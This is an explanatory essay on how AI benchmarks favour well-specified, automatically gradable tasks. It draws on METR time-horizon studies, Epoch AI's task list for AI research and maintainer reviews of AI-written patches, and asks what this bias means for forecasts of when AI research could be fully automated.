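# Benchmark bias toward routine work and forecasts of automated AI research

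## What AI researchers do and what benchmarks measure

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of inventing, building and testing AI models. Part of that work is programming, which AI models now do for long stretches without help, and forecasters want to know when models will be able to do the rest. Full automation could greatly speed up AI development because each generation of models would help make the next, a feedback loop often called an intelligence explosion. Forecasters commonly estimate the date of full automation by trend extrapolation. They take a quantity that has risen steadily, fit a line to it, extend the line into the future and read off the year when it reaches some threshold.

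That quantity is often a result on a capability benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare AI models. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that trends in benchmark results depend heavily on what is easy to measure and may miss much of what researchers do.

### One project, from question to scale-up

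Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants language models to handle longer documents. A standard model compares every piece of its input with every other piece, a step called attention, so a document twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. One possible remedy is sparse attention, in which the model makes only some of these comparisons. Before starting, the researcher has to decide which question to work on, which is called problem selection. In this case, that means choosing to spend the next three months on long documents, when cleaner training data or a better way of training might be a more valuable use of the time.

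The researcher then designs an experiment. A full-sized model is too expensive for a first try, so the researcher picks a small one, an ordinary model to compare it with, and a set of test documents. The choice of documents matters because a model that skips comparisons may do well on news articles but fail on a contract whose last page depends on a definition on the first.

The researcher then writes the new attention code, debugs it, starts the training runs and monitors them for faults. This implementation work takes up most of the project's time.

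Suppose the small model is faster but slightly worse on one test in ten. The drop could be due to chance, a bug or a real drawback of the method, and each would need a different follow-up. Designing experiments and learning from them, once the problem has been chosen, takes experimental taste.

Only a large training run can show whether the method works at full size, and other teams want the same computing power for their own ideas. Someone therefore has to prioritize, which means dividing people, computing power and time among competing projects. If the project is chosen, it also needs leadership, which includes assembling a team, assigning the work and persuading the people in charge of the company's main model to accept the change.

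Research taste is the ability to pick problems worth solving, design informative experiments and interpret their results. It combines problem selection and experimental taste. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste in language models, makes nearly the same division under different names. Strategic taste covers choosing problems and noticing anomalies that deserve a closer look. Tactical taste, which corresponds to experimental taste, covers designing experiments and interpreting ambiguous results. Both save computing power, because a researcher who picks the right experiment can learn from one run what a less able colleague learns from several.

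### Two maps of the work

In this literature, the division between implementation and the rest of research work goes back to a small set of interviews. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each about their daily work and which parts of it AI might take over. Four of them had helped develop large language models, either at leading companies or in open-source projects. They described a loop of hypotheses, experiments and results, often with smaller loops inside it. For example, a researcher who gets a strange result halfway through a project forms a hypothesis about its cause and tests that first.

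Six of the eight interviewees stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, but their accounts suggested that researchers spend little dedicated time on either. One pointed out that a project on an unimportant topic stays unimportant however well the later work goes. Engineering and debugging were both important and time-consuming. The table lists the steps of the sparse-attention project alongside the expectations Owen drew from the interviews.

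| Step in the example | Kind of work | Expectation in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing long documents as the problem | Problem selection | Harder to automate |
| Choosing the small model, the comparison and the tests | Experimental taste | Unclear |
| Writing and debugging the new code | Implementation | Easier to automate |
| Making the code efficient at large scale | Implementation | Unclear |
| Watching the training runs | Implementation | Easier to automate |
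| Explaining the drop on one test | Experimental taste | Harder to automate |
| Deciding which project gets the large run | Prioritization | Unclear |
| Assembling and directing a team | Leadership | No rating |

The last two rows are the weakest part of the map. Owen put prioritization under detailed planning, next to experiment plans, so the rating is barely relevant to how a company should divide its computing power among teams. Leadership does not appear in the diagram, although six interviewees stressed communication with colleagues and two described their jobs as mainly management.

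The interviews are also dated. In August 2024, two participants expected that within five years AI agents (models that act on their own with tools such as a code editor) would carry out experiments from a plain-language description. Two others expected only modest help, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. All eight nevertheless expected automation over those five years to concentrate on implementation, ahead of forming hypotheses and analyzing results. Eight people are too few to establish how common any view was, but the agreement on this point is some evidence for it because it included both optimists and pessimists.

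Economists who study automation usually work from O\*NET, a US government database that describes about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each. Its entries are too broad to describe AI research usefully. The first task listed for the occupation nearest to an AI researcher is analyzing problems to develop solutions that involve computer hardware and software, which could cover almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's essay of June 2026 therefore gives a separate, much more detailed list for companies at the frontier of AI, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry on the proposal, gives the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

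Each category has several subdivisions. Run, for example, covers monitoring training and test runs, maintaining large computing clusters, and keeping the service that delivers models to users fast and stable. Epoch AI split a task wherever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It also tried to divide tasks that require taste more finely, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. Going by their names, Build and Run contain most of the implementation work, while Decide, Design and Analyze contain most of the work that requires judgment.

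Every task on the list carries a rating for how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| 3 | Does large pieces under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
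| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

The ratings are the judgment of the people who wrote the list, and Epoch AI describes them as quite subjective. The share of tasks at level 5 also would not directly measure how far away full automation is. Some tasks may turn out to be unnecessary. For example, AI systems that have other ways of communicating may never need to write each other memos. AI might also make progress in ways that look nothing like a human research team's work, and a list of human tasks would miss these. The list is most useful as a check on other evidence. When a benchmark score rises, a reader can look up which parts of the job the benchmark's tasks resemble and which parts they leave out.

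### How a benchmark produces a score

Owen also showed the eight interviewees two proposed tests for AI agents. One is taken from the middle of the project described above. The agent receives a body of code and a trained model, replaces the model's attention with sparse attention, trains it a little further and measures its performance. Five of the eight predicted that AI able to automate such subtasks would significantly accelerate AI R&D. The doubters thought the task was too simple or expected unreliable results to cancel the benefit. The test doesn't require the agent to come up with the idea of trying sparse attention, choose the model to try it on, or judge whether the company should pay for a larger run.

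A well-specified task comes with a goal, inputs and a test of success. In a judgment-heavy task, much of the work is deciding what to do or whether the result is good. Benchmarks consist mainly of well-specified tasks, largely because these tasks are easier to score.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical benchmark design. Most of its tasks have written instructions, starting material such as code or data, and a program that scores the outcome. In one task, the model must write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. The scoring program returns a number between 0 and 1. For tasks that allow partial credit, the researchers set a threshold above which an attempt counts as a success. The simplest overall score is the share of attempts that succeed.

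Such percentages are hard to use in a forecast because a score of 60% means different things on different benchmarks, and models soon reach the top of any single scale. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed a common unit called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

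METR measures a model's time horizon in three stages. It first pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, using estimates where it lacks reliable times. AI models then attempt the same tasks. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as the human time grows. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

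Take an invented model that succeeds in 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at four-hour tasks. The logistic curve through those two points, drawn against the logarithm of human time, has a simple formula:

p = h / (h + t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs and h is the time horizon. If h is 60 minutes, the formula gives 60/75, or 80%, for a 15-minute task and 60/300, or 20%, for a four-hour task. The model's 50% time horizon is one hour, even though the example includes no one-hour task, and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. In the real data, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons.

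If one model's curve crosses 50% at one hour and a later model's crosses it at four, the horizon has doubled twice. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and at that rate two doublings would take about 14 months. A forecaster can extend this trend to estimate when the horizon will reach a week or a month.

However, the same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can add more or less difficulty for AI, depending on the starting point. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising an AI system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than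 raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

The term "time horizon" is also easy to misunderstand, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses several of the misunderstandings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model's success can therefore vary widely even among software tasks of similar length, and its time horizon doesn't show this variation.

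### Well-specified, short and junior-level

Critics of benchmarks may describe the tasks as well-specified, short or suited to junior staff. A task can have one of these properties without the others.

The tasks in MirrorCode, a programming benchmark, are well specified but can be long. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, which built the benchmark with METR, explains that a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The goal is clear because the copy should do what the original does. The hardest of the 25 programs would take an engineer weeks to months without AI. In June 2026 the leading model solved 56% of the benchmark, and in a single run on one of the largest tasks, an AI worked for 19 days without human intervention. On coding, at least, progress has been closer to what Owen's two optimists expected than to the pessimists' view.

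Short tasks that require senior judgment are just as common in research. One example Epoch AI gives of a task that needs taste is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable product. A research lead who has the results might decide in half an hour, but there is no answer key to check the decision against at the time.

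Junior work can be poorly specified too. A manager might ask a new employee to read a hundred of a model's failed answers and report anything interesting. The job needs little seniority, but it would be hard to write a program in advance that separates useful reports from useless ones.

The word "junior" can also mislead. METR describes the people whose working times define its time horizons as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They lack the knowledge of a particular project that its regular staff have. On a small set of problems from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes.

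Longer tasks would correct a benchmark's bias toward short ones, and tasks that demand more expertise would correct a bias toward junior work. Neither change would correct a bias toward well-specified tasks, because a benchmark can become longer and harder while people still choose every problem and write every test of success. METR has begun to change its mix of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

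So far, forecasters have mostly extended trends from the older kind of task. Epoch AI contrasts adapting a small language model, which fits easily into a benchmark, with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. Progress on the first may carry over to the second quickly, slowly or only in part. Do the benchmarks behind the forecasts leave out the judgment-heavy part of AI research, and if so, are the forecast dates for automating AI research too early or too late?

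## Why benchmarks favour well-specified tasks

A benchmark maker needs tasks that many models can attempt, several times each, at a tolerable cost. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual choice as a text-only task with easily graded output that an expert can complete in several hours. Together, these practical requirements exclude most of the decisions in a project like the sparse-attention one.

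### What each requirement removes

Automatic scoring probably keeps more poorly specified tasks out of benchmarks than any other requirement. A program scores every task in METR's original time-horizon set. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, draws on real issues from large open-source projects, but Kwa and colleagues note that its makers kept only well-specified issues that a program could check. In the sparse-attention project, a program could check whether the new code runs and how fast it is, but not whether long documents were worth three months of work.

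People could grade such things, but it would take a lot of their time. Tom Adamczewski, who developed MirrorCode, says in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that human grading used to be impractical because benchmarks had about a thousand samples. METR had people grade attempts at a handful of issues from its own code as they would a colleague's work. Maintainers of the code took 3.5 minutes per attempt on average and their scores correlated at 88 to 91%, while contractors took 8 minutes and their scores correlated at only 50 to 60%. Consistent grading therefore required the time of METR's own staff. At 3.5 minutes per attempt, grading 170 tasks with eight attempts each would take about 79 hours for every new model.

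A benchmark task also has to make sense to an outsider. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a maintainer fixing a bug, who remembers earlier bugs in the same software and knows whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. A benchmark can easily describe the bug, but to include the choice between patch and repair, it would also have to explain the organization's priorities, which would settle much of the question. Benchmarks leave out teamwork for a similar reason. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons says that all its tasks are self-contained and that none involves a back-and-forth with a person, whereas most months-long human projects require collaboration.

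Building a benchmark that reports results in human hours also requires paying people to do the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Of about 460 attempts at tasks from HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's set, only 286 were successful and usable. Long tasks quickly become unaffordable. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) valued their experts' time at $119 an hour in *TasteVal*, a test of experimental taste. At that rate, one attempt at a task that takes a working month (167 hours) would cost about $20,000, whether or not it succeeded. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, it raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The times for most of METR's longer tasks are still estimates. Decisions that take a year to prove right or wrong are far outside this range.

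Hardware also limits what benchmarks can test. Each TasteVal attempt may use a single H100, a high-end AI chip, for up to 40 hours. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026), a set of 20 machine-learning research tasks, allowed each attempt one chip for 24 hours. In its tests, 14 agents each attempted every task at least 10 times. That makes at least 2,800 attempts, which would take at least 67,200 hours of chip time if each ran for the full 24 hours. An attempt with so little hardware can test sparse attention on a small model, but it leaves out large training runs and decisions about which projects get them.

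Finally, a benchmark should give the same work the same score each time. TasteVal uses tasks with little random variation in scoring, which typically takes under 10 minutes. Lupidi and colleagues built AIRS-Bench from public leaderboards, requiring an available dataset, separate training and test data, and a best result published between 2020 and 2025. They built about 100 tasks and kept 20 to keep the benchmark manageable and accurate. This process excludes any question that nobody has yet turned into a dataset with a leaderboard, although finding such questions is a large part of problem selection. Benchmarks also leave out one-off decisions, because a research lead can't divide the same year's computing budget twice and compare the results.

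### Gradable tasks become training material

Automatic scoring also affects what models learn. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behavior that led to higher scores more likely. AI companies make heavy use of a version in which a program scores the attempts. A benchmark task already includes the instructions, starting material and scoring program that this method needs.

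METR's January note points out that any task a program can grade can also serve as a training environment. To build gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance at all, a benchmark maker would therefore have to create more realistic environments than the ones AI companies use for training, which the note describes as hard.

This can happen without any cheating. METR keeps most of its HCAST tasks private, but a company that has never seen them can still train on thousands of tasks of the same kind. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, raises this problem in the discussion with Adamczewski. If a model improves on two very different private benchmarks at once, its general ability may have grown, or the company may have bought a training environment that resembles one of them.

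If training concentrates on work that can be graded, scores should rise fastest on that work. Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review supports this idea, though METR's note doesn't draw that conclusion. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where programs can check solutions. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

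This is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is. Larger models and better data also raise coding scores, and skills learned on gradable tasks may carry over to other work. Still, as companies train on more gradable tasks, a benchmark made of such tasks resembles the training material more closely, which may account for part of a steeper fitted trend.

### An audit of the main benchmarks

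The table compares seven benchmarks relevant to AI research, using Epoch AI's six categories of research work: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The HCAST row covers only the 97 HCAST tasks in METR's original time-horizon set, which deal with software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench consists of seven research engineering problems. MLE-bench reuses 75 contests from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. PaperBench tests whether models can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers.

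| Benchmark | Who chooses the problem | Who or what defines success | Human time | Categories mainly covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | METR | METR's scoring programs | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Build |
| RE-Bench | METR | A scoring program, with experts' average score as the bar | 8 hours, fixed in advance | Design, Build, Run, Analyze |
| MLE-bench | Contest organizers | The contest's metric | Varies by contest | Design, Build, Run, Analyze |
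| PaperBench | The researchers who wrote the papers | Detailed grading rubrics | Varies by paper | Build, Run, Analyze |
| AIRS-Bench | Benchmark makers, from 17 papers | The papers' metrics, with the best published score as the bar | No set time | Design, Build, Run, Analyze |
| MirrorCode | Epoch AI and METR | The original program's output | Up to months, by estimate | Build |
| TasteVal | Jaffe and Sherburn | A scoring program | Up to 120 hours, including waiting for experiments | Design, Analyze |

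The categories are approximate, since a benchmark can cover only a small part of a kind of work. The human times also differ in meaning. RE-Bench's eight hours are a time limit within which experts did as well as they could, and Kwa and colleagues used the experts' average score as the threshold for success.

In every row, someone other than the model chooses the problem, and none of the seven benchmarks mainly tests Decide or Communicate. Lupidi and colleagues describe AIRS-Bench as covering the full research lifecycle, including idea generation, and credit RE-Bench and MLE-bench with testing hypothesis generation too. They are right that the model has to come up with a method. In one AIRS-Bench task, for example, it must build a system that solves short mathematical word problems, and it receives no starting code. But the instructions name the problem, the dataset and the measure of accuracy,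 and they include the scoring program, so the model can't earn points by concluding that a different problem would be a better use of the time.

A test of Decide needs some other standard of success. TASTE, which Anthropic presents as a benchmark of research judgment, uses experienced AI safety researchers' preferences between the two research proposals in each of 92 pairs.

Doubts about what a score represents extend well beyond research benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, an Oxford-led review by Bean and colleagues (2025), 29 experts examined 445 language model benchmarks. They found recurring problems in the choice of tasks and scoring methods that weaken claims about what the benchmarks measure.

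### METR's messiness rubric

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the gap between benchmark tasks and real work. They listed 16 features they expected to make real tasks harder than their benchmark tasks and to affect how well AI agents perform. Two contractors and a researcher labeled each HCAST and RE-Bench task for these features, and a task scored one point for each feature it had.

| Feature | What earns the point |
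|---|---|
| Real-life source | The task represents a whole real-world job, or comes from a real problem that nobody has simplified |
| Limited resource | Success depends on rationing something that runs out, such as guesses |
| Hard to reset | The model can't easily return to the starting state |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weak human performer could well make an early error that permanently lowers the score |
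| Changing environment | Conditions change even if the model does nothing |
| Unclear causes | It is hard to tell which effects come from the model's own actions |
| Not purely automatic scoring | A program can't do all of the grading |
| Unstated purpose | An answer can meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the grading checks for this |
| Unclear scoring | Missing information about the scoring leaves the best course of action uncertain |
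| Opponents | Other agents or programs exploit weak play |
| No answer checker | The model has to do real work to check its own answer |
| Real-time coordination | The model works with other agents or manages several processes at once |
| Self-modification | The model must change part of itself, or make itself a tool or data |
| Self-improvement | The model must permanently improve its own performance on a wide range of tasks |
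| Information seeking | The model must find out things it couldn't know beforehand |
| Novel situation | An unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty |

The tasks averaged 3.2 points out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Jaffe and Sherburn give a slightly higher average, about 3.7, for METR's first time-horizon tasks and rate their own eight TasteVal tasks at 7.5. They caution that they assigned that score themselves and that the features their tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research. For instance, every TasteVal task has a clear measure of progress, and none requires real-time coordination with other agents.

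Another reason the total is a rough guide is that only four of the 16 features directly concern how well the task defines and reveals success: scoring that isn't purely automatic, an unstated purpose, unclear scoring and the lack of an answer checker. A poker match would earn points for its opponents, its limited supply of chips and its irreversible mistakes, even though its goal is very clear. None of the features concerns who chose the problem, so a task could score 16 out of 16 without testing problem selection.

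### Are the tasks junior-level?

There is some basis for calling benchmark tasks junior-level work. Kwa and colleagues expect that people with a few years of professional experience could solve most HCAST tasks. Organizations also tend to give new staff a defined problem and let senior colleagues choose the problem, so a task with complete instructions resembles a junior assignment.

Carrying out the instructions can take much more skill, however. In one eight-hour task in METR's set, the goal is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. The solution requires custom code for graphics chips, and every existing function must still work. This is specialist work, but it has a numerical target. For TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had research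 experience directly related to their tasks, but they too started from a problem and a score that someone else had chosen.

MirrorCode combines long tasks with an unusually exact specification. The model has to write a copy of an existing program. It can run the original on any input to see what the program does, and it receives the documentation and a set of example tests. Epoch AI describes these materials as a precise specification of how the new software should behave. To pass, the copy must produce exactly the same output as the original in every test, including tests the model hasn't seen. The model still makes real design decisions, since it has to work out a structure for the whole program.

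One of the programs to rebuild in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, took 14 hours at a cost of $251. The best copies passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI calls this near-perfect, but the benchmark doesn't count it as a full solution.

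The human time is a guess, as the width of the range suggests, and the model may have seen gotree's source code during training. Epoch AI doesn't think memorization explains most of the benchmark's results, because models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some they did show signs of having memorized. Adamczewski offers another explanation for why models can keep working productively for so long, which is that they can tell how much of a task remains when it is precise enough.

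FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark from Epoch AI, separates skill from specification even further. It consists of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, so they are well above junior level, but programs can check proposed solutions. According to Burnham, the main constraint on building the benchmark was a shortage of ideas for suitable problems, and he doubts that AI is good at finding them. The benchmark therefore tests models only on solving problems that mathematicians have found.

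The evidence fits a bias toward well-specified work better than a bias toward junior work. Success on gotree shows that a model can do weeks of expert programming from an exact description, but gives little evidence about whether the model could decide which program a research team needs.

### Makers drop the tasks that models solve

Another pressure on the choice of tasks lowers scores. A benchmark that every model passes can't show which model is better, so makers look for tasks that current models fail. In its January note, METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. Kwa and colleagues cite two question sets that were filtered more directly, HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers kept problems that the best models of the time got wrong.

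Benchmark makers also remove tasks once models can solve them. The full MirrorCode benchmark has 25 programs, for example, but its leaderboard excludes the 10 small ones. A model that can rebuild all 10 small programs and 6 of the other 15 would score 64% on the full benchmark and 40% on the leaderboard. A forecaster who compares scores from before and after such a change could mistake the lower score for a slowdown in AI progress.

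Time horizons are less exposed to this problem because METR keeps tasks of very different lengths, including some that take a person one second. They are limited instead by a shortage of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of 228 tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solve almost all of them. METR had hoped that MirrorCode would supply longer tasks, but a commenter writing for METR on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* says that the new tasks were less representative of those already in the set.

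Requiring gradable answers raises models' scores and dropping solved tasks lowers them, but there is no reason to expect these two selection effects to cancel out. The tasks that replace the solved ones usually have to be gradable too, so a benchmark maker who repeats this process ends up with harder programming and mathematics tasks but still lacks tasks that rely heavily on judgment.

Epoch AI's essay on reasoning benchmarks suggests relaxing at least one constraint of older benchmarks. Adding images, lengthening the tasks or going beyond what experts can do would still allow automatic scoring. The essay's fourth suggestion is to accept outputs that are hard to grade, preferably where people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, official judges graded AI proofs by the criteria they used for students. METR also used human graders in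 its November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America, one task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the results.

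## What happens to scores when tasks are messy or judged whole

Researchers can measure how much tidy tasks and automatic scoring raise benchmark scores by keeping the kind of work the same and changing only how messy the tasks are or how they are graded. Nearly all such comparisons use software tasks. The difference can be in the level of scores, the rate at which they improve, or both.

Suppose a series of models raises its time horizon on tidy tasks from one hour to four hours in 14 months. If the horizon on messy tasks rises from 15 minutes to one hour over the same period, there is a gap only in level, because the messy horizon stays a quarter as long and doubles just as quickly. If it rises only from 15 to 30 minutes, there is also a gap in rate, and the messy horizon shrinks from a quarter of the tidy one to an eighth. A gap in rate matters more to a long-range forecast because it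 keeps widening. An experiment with a single model can detect only a gap in level, so detecting a gap in rate requires testing several models of different ages under both conditions.

### Messier tasks in METR's own set

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the revised version of their time-horizon paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) looked for both gaps. They used their 16-point messiness rubric, about 100 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and models released between early 2023 and spring 2025. They compared each task's actual success rate with the rate predicted from its length alone. On HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8.1%. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that remained after accounting for length.

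If that straight line held from the average benchmark task to a good research paper, which scores 9 to 15 points for messiness, success would fall by 47% to 96%. This estimate is little more than a guess, because no task in the set was that messy and Kwa and colleagues offer the line only as a rough approximation.

The study found no difference in how fast models improved on messier and tidier tasks. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. The same models attempted both halves, so the design could have revealed a large difference in the rate of improvement. But the messier tasks were only somewhat less tidy than the others, so the comparison provides little evidence about work as messy as a research project.

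Kwa and colleagues chose messiness features that they expected to trouble the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the effect of messiness and makes the estimate less reliable for later models. Changes that make a task harder for people can also make it easier for a model. In one task, which was to find a fact in a collection of documents, Kwa and colleagues scrambled the file names and gave a vaguer description of where to look. People took 53 minutes on average instead of 24, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions named a particular report, and o1 often searched for that exact name, failed to find it and guessed. With the vaguer instructions, it searched more widely.

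Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He considers these tasks more realistic and thinks there is a strong case for making performance on them METR's main result. His argument is about the level of performance, which is low partly because messier tasks also tend to be longer.

Witkin also argues that METR may have overestimated how fast time horizons are growing. METR's contractors often worked outside their specialties. He suggests that specialists would finish the long tasks much sooner but save little time on the short ones.

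The few direct comparisons weaken Witkin's argument, though they cover too few issues to settle it. On METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that maintainers were at least 14 times as fast as contractors on three five-minute issues, but only about 5.5 times as fast on a 20-minute one. They saw a similar pattern on SWE-bench Verified, where annotators had estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who already knew the code a little. Contractors took far longer than estimated on the easiest issues and about as long as estimated on harder ones. The doubling time on that benchmark was also shorter, at about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks.

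### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

The same tasks can be graded in different ways. In a small test by Kwa and colleagues on METR's own code, maintainers graded the work of three models from 2024, and every model averaged close to zero on four of the six issues. One of these issues required only simple comments in ten files. A maintainer finished it in less than five minutes, but the models failed in about 30 attempts.

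METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two kinds of grading directly. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had resolved these issues in 1.3 hours on average. METR scored each attempt automatically by running the tests that the human developer had written for that issue, without showing them to the agent. The agent passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

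METR staff then graded one attempt at each of 15 issues holistically, asking whether the project could merge the code (accept it into the main version) without substantial further work. None of the 15 attempts met this standard, including the four that had passed every test.

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
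| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults, such as wordy or fragile code | 64% | 50% |

Every attempt had at least three of these problems. In one attempt that passed the tests, the agent had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting emoji. Its function worked just like the human version, but it was wordier, ignored an existing helper function, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it. The average estimate was 26 minutes for the four attempts that passed and 42 minutes for all 15. So even when the main function worked, fixing the remaining problems would take about a third of the time the human developer originally spent.

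Most of these faults violate conventions an agent could learn by reading the rest of the project. The stricter grading therefore mainly revealed unfinished work, and it provides less evidence about whether a model can choose a good problem or interpret a surprising result.

METR adds several caveats. Both projects are large and mature, with higher standards than much everyday software. The agent was basic, and better instructions might have prevented some of the faults. The repair times are rough because METR's reviewers estimated them by comparing the agent's code with the human solution. None of the agent's attempts succeeded, but there were only 15, so the true share of mergeable code could still be as high as about 20%.

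The experiment tested only one model, so it can't detect a difference in rates of improvement. METR's impression was that agents were making partial progress on documentation and code quality, and that these might be improving about as fast as core programming, but from a lower level. Further progress may depend largely on whether language models can judge such qualities well enough to provide a training signal. If they can, AI companies could train models to improve on these qualities much as they now train them to pass tests.

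### Maintainers review patches that pass

A larger follow-up in March 2026 did include models of different ages, with five released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI, a model in that benchmark receives a project's code and a description of an issue, then writes a patch, or set of changes to the code. A program applies the patch and runs the tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues, without being told whether a person or a model had written them.

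Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also had them review 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The gap in scores appeared in all three projects.

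Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write tests for one particular change, so they may reject a different but correct solution. This seems to matter little here, because when METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 issues, it found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of those issues.

The result is milder than the complete failure of August 2025, but the two aren't directly comparable. The human patches for the SWE-bench issues changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier experiment. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been a problem in all four earlier attempts that passed.

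METR converted both sets of scores into time horizons:

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The choice of grader also changes how the models rank. GPT-5 scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4 when graded by the tests but lower when graded by the maintainers, who found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

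The evidence that maintainers' scores rise more slowly than automatic scores is much weaker. Their yearly rise was 9.6 percentage points smaller, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, maintainers' scores rose faster than automatic scores.

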